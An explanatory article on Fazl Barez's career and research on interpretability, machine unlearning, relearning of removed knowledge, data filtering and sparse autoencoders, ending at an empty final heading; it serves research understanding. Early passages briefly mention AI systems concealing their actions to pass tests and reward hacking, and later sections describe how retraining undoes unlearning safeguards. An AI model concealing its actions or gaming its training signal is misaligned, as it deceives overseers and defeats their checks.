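# Fazl Barez on interpretability, machine unlearning and the limits of removing concepts from AI models

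## Fazl Barez's career and the ideas his research uses

Fazl Barez is an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab. He works mainly on mechanistic interpretability and machine unlearning. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows specified knowledge or behaviour, while keeping the rest intact. Barez also writes about how regulators could use evidence about a model's internal workings. The Foresight Institute's profile of him opens with the question that connects this work, which is how people can make AI systems that they can "inspect, correct, and trust".

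The question is hard because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how the finished system works. Developers can test a model by its outputs alone, which is called behavioural evaluation. But in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Barez wrote that strong test performance "does not necessarily mean a system will behave safely in a new situation". The failures that worry him include systems that pursue unintended goals or conceal their actions, and concealment may well help a system pass its tests.

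Barez asks whether understanding a model's internal mechanisms can help people evaluate and control behaviour that testing alone rarely catches. He thinks researchers should test a plausible explanation of a mechanism by intervening on the part of the model it identifies, checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and then trying the explanation on new examples. He is also cautious about a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Fluent reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually caused the output. He also wants outside evaluators, policymakers and the public to be able to assess the evidence.

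### From economics to AI safety

Barez earned a BA in economics and an MSc in statistics, then a PhD in AI at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. He worked as a data scientist at the bank RBS and at The Data Lab, an innovation centre, and he worked on a budgeting tool for economic forecasting at NatWest Group. He told the Foresight Institute that he was a research intern at Huawei from July 2020 to February 2021, working on recommender systems, and an applied science intern at Amazon from September 2021 to April 2022, working on interpretability.

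His early safety research had little to do with language models. In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) wrote expert safety knowledge as rules in formal logic and rewarded a learning agent when its predicted next state obeyed them. Compliance with the rules reached 95%, compared with 16% for a standard method without them, but the agent earned a quarter less task reward.

At Oxford he joined the Torr Vision Group, run by Philip Torr, and led its safety research. In *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), he and Torr proposed a way to calculate how far a norm (a rule of behaviour) moves a simulated world toward the states that someone with a given value would prefer. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023), which he wrote with Ondrej Bohdal, Timothy Hospedales and Torr, argues that unfair AI systems can deepen biases over time and put a society under stress.

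He is also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and has written several papers with David Krueger, who also has ties to Cambridge. Krueger and Torr, but not Barez, co-wrote the best-known survey from this group of researchers, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). It describes 18 unsolved problems, including the lack of faithful tools for explaining what models do.

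The Oxford Martin School's profile of Dr Fazl Barez also lists a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship at RAND, the American policy research organisation, and a research consultancy at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Barez says he worked with Anthropic's alignment team in 2024 and 2025 on deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training signal without doing the intended task. He and Robert Trager are now co-principal investigators at the Technical Safety and Governance (TSG) Lab.

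Barez also has commercial ties. The business directory The Org names him as a co-founder of Tangentic, a firm that works on reliable AI deployment. On his website, Barez says that he advises the AI company Martian and wants to commercialise interpretability research through startups, and he lists OpenAI and Anthropic among his funders. He therefore has a possible financial interest when he argues that auditors need tools for looking inside models. That interest matters when weighing his recommendations, though it does not change what his experiments found.

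### Apart Research and the newcomers

Barez was co-director and head of research at Apart Research, an organisation that brings people into AI safety through weekend hackathons. Between November 2022 and its funding appeal about a year later, it held 19 hackathons, at which 1,248 participants submitted 209 projects. Most projects ended with the hackathon, but in 2023 the most promising teams went on to an online fellowship of three to six months. The 24 fellows that year ran their own projects and became first authors, with experienced researchers as mentors.

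Two projects that went further came out of a single hackathon, and the organisers thanked Barez in *Results from the interpretability hackathon* for helping to run it. Alex Foote wrote a program to find what makes a given neuron, a single unit inside a network, respond. It took a sentence that activated the neuron strongly, cut it to the shortest fragment that still did so, and then swapped in likely substitutes for the remaining words to see which kept the neuron active. Neel Nanda, one of the judges, liked the idea but spotted an error. A neuron in this kind of model responds only to text up to its own position, so cutting later words has no effect. Foote later led *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a tool that turns a neuron's behaviour into a readable diagram, with Nanda and Barez as co-authors. Barez writes that OpenAI adopted the algorithm to evaluate its own interpretability methods.

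Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates examined ROME, a technique for rewriting one fact inside a language model. They used it to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, but the edit also affected an unrelated fact. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome". The usual test for side effects had missed this kind of error. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Barez and their co-authors then built a harder test, described in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023), and recent editing methods did badly on it. Barez was one of three authors credited with equal contributions. The paper is an early example of a problem that recurs in his work, that a correction can pass the test designed for it and still disturb the rest of the model.

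Other collaborators also came through Apart, though their work with Barez is harder to trace to a single weekend. Michelle Lo, then also at Imperial College London, shares equal credit with Barez for *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024). Clement Neo co-wrote a post about a single neuron in the language model GPT-2, which the forum LessWrong files under Apart Research, and was later first author of two conference papers with Barez. According to FAR.AI's profile, Philip Quirke had been a software architect and an agile coach, and had no AI experience before Apart. Quirke now works at Martian, as does Michael Lan, whom Barez also mentored. Lan, Quirke and Barez have continued to work together, including on *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls for shared guidelines on checking interpretability experiments.

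These examples are all successes, and Apart tells several of them in appeals for donations. In November 2025 Apart Research counted more than 5,000 hackathon participants, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at other organisations. Those totals cover the whole organisation. The papers show only that Barez repeatedly helped first-time researchers turn rough projects into publications, sometimes as an equal contributor.

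He also worked as a machine learning tutor at Edinburgh in 2019 and 2020. According to his University of Oxford profile, he now teaches two courses there, one on AI safety and alignment and the other on interpretability. In July 2024 he was one of seven organisers of a one-day workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. The organisers announced it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* as the first academic workshop on the subject, and accepted 93 papers. In their call for papers on the ICML workshop site, they invited negative results, raised the complaint that researchers cherry-pick toy tasks, and asked for cases in which interpretability beats simpler methods in a "fair fight".

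### The basic terms, with place names as the example

Lo and colleagues worked with small language models that mark the names of places in text. Given "Amina flew from Lagos to Oslo", such a model should mark only "Lagos" and "Oslo". Each model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a number, called its activation, for every word or word fragment in the text. Some neurons have very different activations for place names than for other words.

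Lo and colleagues found them by averaging each neuron's activation over words labeled "location" and over words without that label, then ranking the neurons by the size of the difference. If a neuron averages 4.1 on places and 0.3 elsewhere, its score is 3.8. The method ignores the sign of the difference, so a neuron that is less active on place names can rank as high as one that is more active.

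A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something recognisable, such as place names. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron might respond to both "Lagos" and "otter", so disabling it to remove the place-name feature would also damage the model's handling of animals, but leaving it active would preserve part of the feature. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to overlap.

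Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If *x* is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *f* is the strength of that pattern for the current word, and *n* is usually much larger than the number of neurons. In the standard version, training penalises two things: the error in the approximation and the total of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. With luck, one of the patterns that remain active on "Lagos" and "Oslo" corresponds to places and nothing else. A researcher still has to check, because the training procedure rewards compact descriptions and has no notion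 of what a place is.

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a hypothetical circuit for the place-name model, one component might record that "from" came just before, another might respond to the capital letter, and a third might combine the two to output "location". Quirke and Barez (2023) worked out a real circuit in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add five-digit numbers. For a typical digit of the answer, one component adds the two digits in that column while two others check for a carry from the right. To test this account, they replaced each component's output with its average value. On sums that needed no carry, replacing the adding component raised the model's error score from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing either of the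 others raised it only to 0.08.

Their analysis also predicted that the model should get sums wrong when a carry ripples through several columns, as in 445 + 555, because it writes its answer from left to right and uses only a few neighbouring columns for each digit. Tests confirmed this. Such sums are rare enough that a good average score can hide the problem, which is the gap Barez described to the Future of Life Institute. The model has only one layer and only does addition, so it is far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

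Pruning means disabling chosen neurons by setting their weights to zero. Lo and colleagues write it as

*W*′ = *W* ⊙ *Φ*

where *W* is the table of the model's weights and *Φ* is a table of the same size, with zeros for the chosen neurons and ones everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry, so the chosen neurons drop out and the others stay as they were.

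Pruning is one way to attempt machine unlearning, a term that covers two different tasks. In the first, a person asks a company to delete their data. Suppose the place-name model trained on Amina's travel diary, and she wants it removed. The model should end up as if it had trained on everything except the diary, which is a clear goal, at least in principle. Engineers know which records to remove, and they can compare the result with a model trained without them.

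The second job is to remove a capability, something a model can do by combining many pieces of knowledge. For example, a more powerful model might be able to work out where Amina lives from passing remarks in her messages. No single record contains that ability. It draws on knowledge of bus routes, weather, local slang and shop names, all of which has harmless uses, and a model that has lost every street name might still work out where she lives. There is also no obvious model to compare with, because it is unclear which training data one would have left out. Barez's work on unlearning for safety is mainly about this second job, and the University of Oxford lists among his projects removing dangerous capabilities without harming general performance.

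Removal also has to last through further training, which can bring back the removed knowledge or performance. This return is called relearning. When Lo and colleagues pruned the place-name neurons from their models and resumed training, performance recovered within a few passes through the data.

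## Can a concept or capability be removed from a trained model?

Barez holds that current unlearning methods often hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that even deleting facts perfectly would not limit what a model can do, because the model might rebuild a dangerous skill from harmless knowledge. The two claims need different evidence, because a relearning experiment can test whether knowledge survived an edit but can't show that a model without that knowledge is safe.

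### The pruning experiment

Barez's early evidence on hidden knowledge came from the place-name experiment that he, Lo and colleagues published in 2024. The experiment used DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and the full task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The researchers pruned the half of each model's neurons that ranked highest for place names, then retrained the model on the same kind of labeled sentences for up to eight passes, or epochs.

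They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards a model both for finding the names and for not marking anything else. Pruning cut DistilBERT's F1 score across all types of name from 0.937 to 0.034, but two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. On place names alone, the score in one run fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941.

To find out where the concept had returned, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again and counted how many of the strongest responders were in each layer, or processing stage. The share in layer 6, the last in DistilBERT, fell from 22.08% to 8.98%, while the share in layer 4 rose from 13.51% to 20.11%. Neurons that came to respond to place names tended to have responded to similar concepts before. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining.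 Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship between a neuron's earlier and later concepts is loose.

The evidence for the apparent move to earlier layers is weaker than the evidence for the recovery. Pruning disabled more neurons in layer 6 than in any other layer, so fewer remained there to count, and the remaining neurons in layers 5 and 6 still ranked highest on average. The DistilGPT2 figures also conflict. Layer 6 holds 25.8% of the untouched model's strongest neurons in the concept-pruning results, but only 7.0% in the random-pruning results. The "retrained" column for concept pruning closely matches the "untouched" column for random pruning in every layer, so two columns may be swapped in the paper. If so, the concept moved toward the last layer in that model.

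The recovery doesn't show that knowledge survived, because the pruned model could have learned the task afresh from the 7,140 labeled place names in the training set. Lo and colleagues did not compare it with a model that had never learned the concept, so they could not tell how much of the quick recovery came from surviving knowledge.

The DistilGPT2 results raise further doubts. Disabling random neurons cut the model's score from 0.443 to 0.219, while disabling the supposed place-name neurons cut it only from 0.434 to 0.385, so the ranking evidently missed many of the neurons the task depended on. Retraining then raised the concept-pruned model's score to 0.507, well above its original 0.434. The original model had trained on the task for only three epochs, so the extra training probably explains the gain.

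The models were also tiny by current standards. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters (adjustable weights) and DistilGPT2 has 82 million. The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion, but the 12 layers in its results match the smallest version, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The experiment does show that pruning offers little lasting protection against someone who can retrain the model on relevant examples.

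In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Barez and their co-authors detected side effects from editing single facts in a model. Newer methods have largely reduced these side effects, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

### Comparison with a model that never learned

Most unlearning methods train the model further instead of disabling neurons. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reviewed the main ones. Barez conceived and led that paper and wrote most of it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. It uses the loss

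*L* = −E[log *M*(*y* | *x*)]

where *x* is a passage from the material to be forgotten, *y* is its correct continuation, *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that continuation, and E is the average over all such passages. Ordinary training lowers *L*, and gradient ascent raises it. If the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the average. Pushing the probability down to 0.01 raises its contribution to 4.6.

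Gradient ascent also tends to damage other knowledge that depends on the same weights. Developers usually add a second loss term that penalises changes on unrelated text. Another method, representation misdirection, trains the model so that dangerous text produces internal activations resembling random noise.

Barez and colleagues argue that such methods mostly mask a capability and leave the patterns behind it in place. A different group, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. By that measure, the bilingual model had lost its ability in Korean.

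When the researchers trained both models on Korean text, however, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same English-only predictions, and it learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model. The result was similar when they replaced Korean with multiplication and division. This supports Barez's claim much better than the pruning experiment does, because the models behaved alike and had the same material to learn from, so the difference came from the old weights.

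The deciding test is therefore whether a treated model relearns the material faster than a model that never saw it. If so, the treated model still had some of the knowledge. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) set a matching standard for concept removal. The treated model should be indistinguishable from one trained without any example of the concept, including examples the developer never listed. They concede that nobody may be able to list them all. Korean text is easy to separate from English, but text relevant to biological weapons overlaps with ordinary virology.

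### Attempts at lasting removal

Barez has also worked on a more durable method. He was the fourth of five authors when Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, which edits a concept out of a model's weights. It works on the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. The output of such a layer is a sum

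MLP(*x*) = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

where each *a* is a neuron's activation for the current input *x*, and each *v* is the fixed list of weights through which that neuron contributes to the output.

PISCES passes every *v* through a sparse autoencoder to see which features it contains. To remove baseball, the researchers look for features that strongly affect the probability of baseball words, and check the candidates by hand. When one of those features is strong in a *v*, they set the feature's strength to a negative number, rebuild the *v* and put it back into the model. They leave the other *v*s alone, because each reconstruction introduces a small error.

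They tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared it with representation misdirection (RMU), a fine-tuning method called ELM, and two fact-editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. After each removal they retrained the model on text about the concept, leaving out any passage that contained an answer to the test questions. Answers that came back had therefore probably survived inside the model. The table gives accuracy on the removed concept as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

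| Method | Gemma, after removal | Gemma, after retraining | Llama, after removal | Llama, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 |

In Llama, the rival methods had hidden almost all of the targeted knowledge rather than deleting it. PISCES did clearly better, but about two-thirds of the original accuracy still came back. On Gemma, MEMIT nearly matched PISCES, but only by badly damaging the model, which kept 57% of its score on a general-knowledge test, compared with 97% under PISCES. AlphaEdit did the same damage, although it is described in the 2026 survey as having fewer side effects. Removing a whole concept evidently damages a model more than changing one fact does.

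The survey by Barez and colleagues presents PISCES as an answer to relearning but leaves out these retraining figures. They matter because a developer who checked accuracy only straight after removal would think the concept was almost gone. The main PISCES results also include no comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept, so they can't show how close the method comes to real deletion.

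PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having found a clean feature for the concept. It worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball and less well on uranium, which is closer to the knowledge that worries safety researchers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared PISCES with RMU on eight concepts and found little difference in immediate suppression. Accuracy scores on open-ended questions were 6.5 on Gemma and 5.3 on Llama after PISCES, against 8.2 and 4.8 after RMU. The advantage of PISCES, if it holds up, is that its removals are harder to undo by retraining.

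Lee and colleagues had more success by training a new model instead of keeping the old weights. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then used distillation, which trains a new model to copy the outputs of an existing one. Because the new model started from random weights, it learned the behaviour that the unlearned model still showed without the capabilities that remained hidden in the old weights. It relearned Korean or multiplication far more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen them.

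Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried a partial reset:

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the size of the noise, and *α* sets how much of the old model to overwrite. They then repaired the damaged model by training it to copy the unlearned one. More overwriting took more computing power but made relearning slower. At the strongest setting, the result matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing power.

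That seriously challenges any claim that unlearning can only hide knowledge, but so far the near-perfect results come from small models and artificial tasks. When Lee and colleagues tried the partial reset on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, it slowed relearning but lowered the general-knowledge score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger run.

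Developers can also keep dangerous text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology text that could help with biological threats. Three of them, Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, had also co-written *Open Problems*. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, while a milder version used a second model to keep harmless ones during the last stage of training. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

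They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could guess and added a version that didn't show the answer options. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on general tests as those trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

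O'Brien and colleagues also took models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous material, and trained them further on general Wikipedia articles. The dangerous knowledge quickly returned in these models but did not appear in the filtered ones. The articles were not about biological threats, so the circuit-broken models had probably never lost the knowledge.

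Filtering is currently the strongest defense against relearning, but it works by preventing learning, so it cannot remove anything from a model that already exists. Its resistance is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands, and that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the scarcity of high-quality dangerous data to be the bigger obstacle. Assembling the benchmark they used, with its accompanying texts, cost more than $200,000.

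### What a model can do without the facts

Barez and colleagues argue that even if one of these methods worked perfectly, the model could still be dangerous, because it could recombine the harmless knowledge that remained. For example, a model stripped of known software exploits might devise new ones from basic programming.

They therefore consider data removal more feasible than capability control. A developer can usually identify a person's records, but may find no particular documents that gave the model a capability. Even data removal isn't exact, since privacy law treats data as either deleted or not, while current tests can only estimate how much influence the data still has.

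Dual use makes the target even harder to define. A description of a software vulnerability helps both the engineer who fixes it and the attacker who exploits it. A model may also need that knowledge for its own safeguards, since it can't easily warn about a flaw it no longer recognises. Barez and colleagues add that developers would probably have to repeat unlearning as they discovered new dangers. Each round would start from a model slightly damaged by the last, so the losses could build up. Tests of unlearning are also weak, because a model that fails to reproduce a forbidden passage may still be able to reach the same result in another way.

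These are good reasons for caution, but the paper is a literature review with no new experiments. Its evidence that unlearned knowledge returns is much stronger than its evidence that models rebuild lost capabilities from harmless parts. For instance, it suggests that a model might find new routes to a dangerous chemical after unlearning the known ones, but it describes no experiment in which this happened.

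O'Brien and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that rebuilding is easy. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model trained without them has few other ways to learn it. Their filtered models kept their general abilities but scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. If a dangerous project depends on a few scarce facts, removing them could limit the capability. Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

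But these models were weak, and the researchers hadn't trained them to follow instructions. The questions tested recall and didn't require the models to work through a long problem. A model that reasons better might derive answers that these models could not.

A filtered model could also look the facts up. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. Barez's 2026 survey lists retrieval from outside sources as a limit on filtering for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with access to a search tool could read the passage without the model's help. This is much less reassuring if the person needs the model to explain or apply the material than if they only need to find it.

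A model's ability to use facts supplied to it could be an advantage if the company keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model connected to a restricted database, while everyone else gets the same model without it. A vaccine researcher could then use the model with virology it never learned. This would ease the dual-use problem that Barez raises, if the company could tell who deserved access. It would not help once the weights were public, because anyone could then supply the missing documents.

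Relearning speed can't settle the dispute about capabilities, because a model that never saw the dangerous text might still work out the information in it. Researchers would need to compare filtered and unfiltered models on complex tasks that depend on the missing facts, first without outside information and then with a search tool. If the filtered models caught up without the tool as their general reasoning improved, Barez would be right that harmless knowledge is enough for a model to work out dangerous information. If they caught up only with the tool, controlling access to information would matter more than removing more knowledge from the model.

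## What looking inside a model can establish

Barez thinks that evidence from inside a model can show causes that output tests miss, but that it covers only part of the model and needs to be checked by intervention. The strongest case for his view is still the small addition model he and Quirke analyzed in 2023, because anyone can check the explanation by hand.

### A sum the model could not do

Because the model writes its answer from left to right, it needs to know about carries from columns it has not yet written. The three components that Quirke and Barez identified are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Besides the head that adds the column's own digits, one head looks one column to the right and registers whether the digits there make 10 or more, exactly 9, or less. The other looks two columns to the right and registers only whether those digits make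 10 or more. If *s*ₙ is the sum of the two digits in column *n*, counting from the right, the rule is

answer digit = (*s*ₙ + *c*) mod 10

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. The carry *c* is 1 if *s*ₙ₋₁ is at least 10, or if *s*ₙ₋₁ is 9 and *s*ₙ₋₂ is at least 10. Otherwise it is 0.

In 44445 + 55555, the units make 10 and every other column makes 9. A person carries 1 from the units into the tens, which then also make 10, and the carry continues through every column to give 100000. To decide whether to carry into a column, the model's rule uses only the two columns to its right. It gets the tens and hundreds right because the units are within that range. For the thousands, both columns make 9, so the rule gives no carry and the model writes 9. The same happens in the next column, and the result is 099000.

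The model's answer may differ, because Quirke and Barez did not fully work out how it computes the first two digits. They also proposed, but did not test, that a later layer stores the right digit for each of the 60 combinations of the three results. In a follow-up paper, Quirke gives the first model's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901, which fits a simpler rule that looks only one column to the right. Both rules predict the failures on long carries, which are rare enough that a later copy of the model got only about 1.3% of additions wrong.

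### Reusing the addition circuit

The follow-up was by Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They fixed the failure by adding a second layer and training on more sums with long carries. (The extra sums alone had not been enough for the one-layer model.) The new models treat a column that makes 9 as undecided. Each column gets the value 1 if it makes 10 or more, 0 if it makes 8 or less, and U if it makes 9. The model then combines neighbouring values with the rule

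*T*(*X*, *Y*) = *Y* if *X* is U, and *X* otherwise

For 44445 + 55555, the values from left to right are U, U, U, U, 1. Each U takes the value to its right, so every U becomes 1. The model can therefore write 1 as the first digit and then turn each 9 into a 0.

The researchers trained 46 models, 29 of which got fewer than ten answers wrong per million. They found the same steps in all 27 accurate models that did addition, and in four models they traced the carry by swapping activations between sums. To test whether the parts they had identified were enough, they kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model and replaced the output of the others with averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy on addition, but it got nothing right when they kept 48 random components instead.

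The researchers then copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger model and trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The best six-digit model made no errors in a million test questions. Longer problems were harder, and an eight-digit model made 50 addition errors and 1,196 subtraction errors per million. One model received 48 addition components. After training, 42 of them still helped with addition and 40 helped with subtractions that had a positive answer.

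Most of the circuit's components also took on subtraction, so it was no longer the circuit the researchers had verified. When they kept restoring all the inserted weights to their original values during training, a six-digit model made 3,120 subtraction errors per million. Models trained from scratch on both operations could be as accurate as those given the circuit. The verified circuit was a good starting point, but the researchers had to check the finished model again.

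Quirke and colleagues studied models that have about 10 million parameters and only do arithmetic, and they do not claim that commercial language models add in the same way. They cite an analysis which found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combines memorised results with rough estimates of the answer's size.

### From arithmetic to language

Some of the approach carries over. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for circuits that continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B, they found attention heads that help with all three. Disabling these heads in Llama made the model fail on 92–100% of the number sequences and two-digit sums tested, compared with 3–33% for random heads. The result shows that the heads matter, but it explains much less than the addition work does, because the full circuits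 in Llama had 80 to 100 components and the paper interprets only a few.

Barez's other papers on language models also explain parts of a computation. In *Interpreting Context Look-Ups in Transformers* (2024), Neo, Shay Cohen and Barez found that some attention heads respond to a particular context and activate a neuron that makes a specific next word more likely. In an earlier project, Barez, Nanda and others outlined a circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between "he" and "she", and called it preliminary. Neo, Barez and colleagues also studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. When they removed the parts of its input that corresponded to an object, its accuracy at identifying the object fell by more than 70%.

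Luke Marks, Barez and colleagues studied models trained on human feedback. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate the feedback an output would receive. They then compared the estimates with the real feedback to see whether the model had learned what its trainers rewarded. Without an intervention, a probe shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it.

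*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) attempts to describe neurons in bulk. It combines the shortened text fragments for each neuron into a graph of the words that activate it and the context each word needs. Researchers can then search a whole model for, say, neurons that respond to "everyone" after "except", and use each graph to predict when its neuron will be active. In a six-layer model, the average F1 score of these predictions fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract patterns.

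As Barez says, OpenAI used an improved version of the tool to assess SAEs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), its researchers write that they chose it because it takes little compute to run, but that it can capture only very simple patterns.

### Similar features, unreliable detectors

Two papers that Barez helped supervise give quite different impressions of SAEs. The more encouraging one, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), examines whether different models arrange their features in similar ways. Barez also helped with its design and writing.

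The researchers ran the same text through two models, each with its own SAE. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose word-by-word activations correlated most closely with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose features had none of their most strongly activating words in common, and cases in which several features shared a partner. About a fifth of the pairs usually remained.

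Each feature has a fixed pattern, the *d* in the SAE formula, which works like a position on a map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two models may use different axes, so the researchers needed measures that would still match if one map were rotated. One of them, SVCCA, finds the directions along which the paired features line up best and averages the correlations. The other, RSA, calculates the distance between every two features within a model,

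*D*ᵢⱼ = ‖*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ‖

and checks whether both models rank these distances in the same order. On either measure, 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives SVCCA scores, with the average score for random pairings of features as a comparison.

| Models | Layers | Features | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | All that remained | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 and 5 | Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
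| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 and 5 | Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 12 and 14 | Emotions | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 12 and 14 | Countries | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters scored 0.3, using only 7% of the feature pairs. The scores are mostly well above chance, although the result in the last row of the table is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. But the resemblance is loose. The first pair of models scored only 0.195 on RSA, compared with the score of 1 they would get if one map were a rotated copy of the other. Dropping poor matches raised the scores, and each comparison was between models from the same family. The result suggests that related models share part of their organisation.

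The other paper tests whether a feature can serve as a detector. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked in Gemma 2 for features that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. They compared two detectors:

SAE feature: score = *wf* + *b*

Linear probe: score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The first uses the strength *f* of a single SAE feature, and the second, a probe, uses all the activations *x* at that point in the model. In both, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers trained them on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On other SQuAD questions, the probe was about 90% accurate and the best SAE features about 80%.

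The detectors' results on new datasets were erratic. Both did well on equations with a missing value, at least in the later of the two layers tested. A few SAE features matched the probe on another set of questions about passages. Some also did well on questions about whether the model would know a named person's age, where the probe did badly. The SAE features did badly on yes/no questions. The probe's results also varied considerably with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train it. Rewording the prompts made little difference, but the detectors often failed on new kinds of question. Combining several SAE features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

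Heindrich and colleagues found a feature that was more than 80% accurate for each dataset when they searched with examples from that dataset. Their search on SQuAD had picked different features. This is a serious problem for safety work, because a developer looking for an unknown kind of failure has no examples of it to search with.

The two findings are compatible because the first compares different models on the same text, while the second compares different kinds of text in the same model. Suppose two models each have one feature for missing values in equations and another for unfamiliar names, and these features are in matching positions. Their feature spaces would look alike, but a detector built on the equation feature would miss unfamiliar names in both.

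### Does understanding make models safer?

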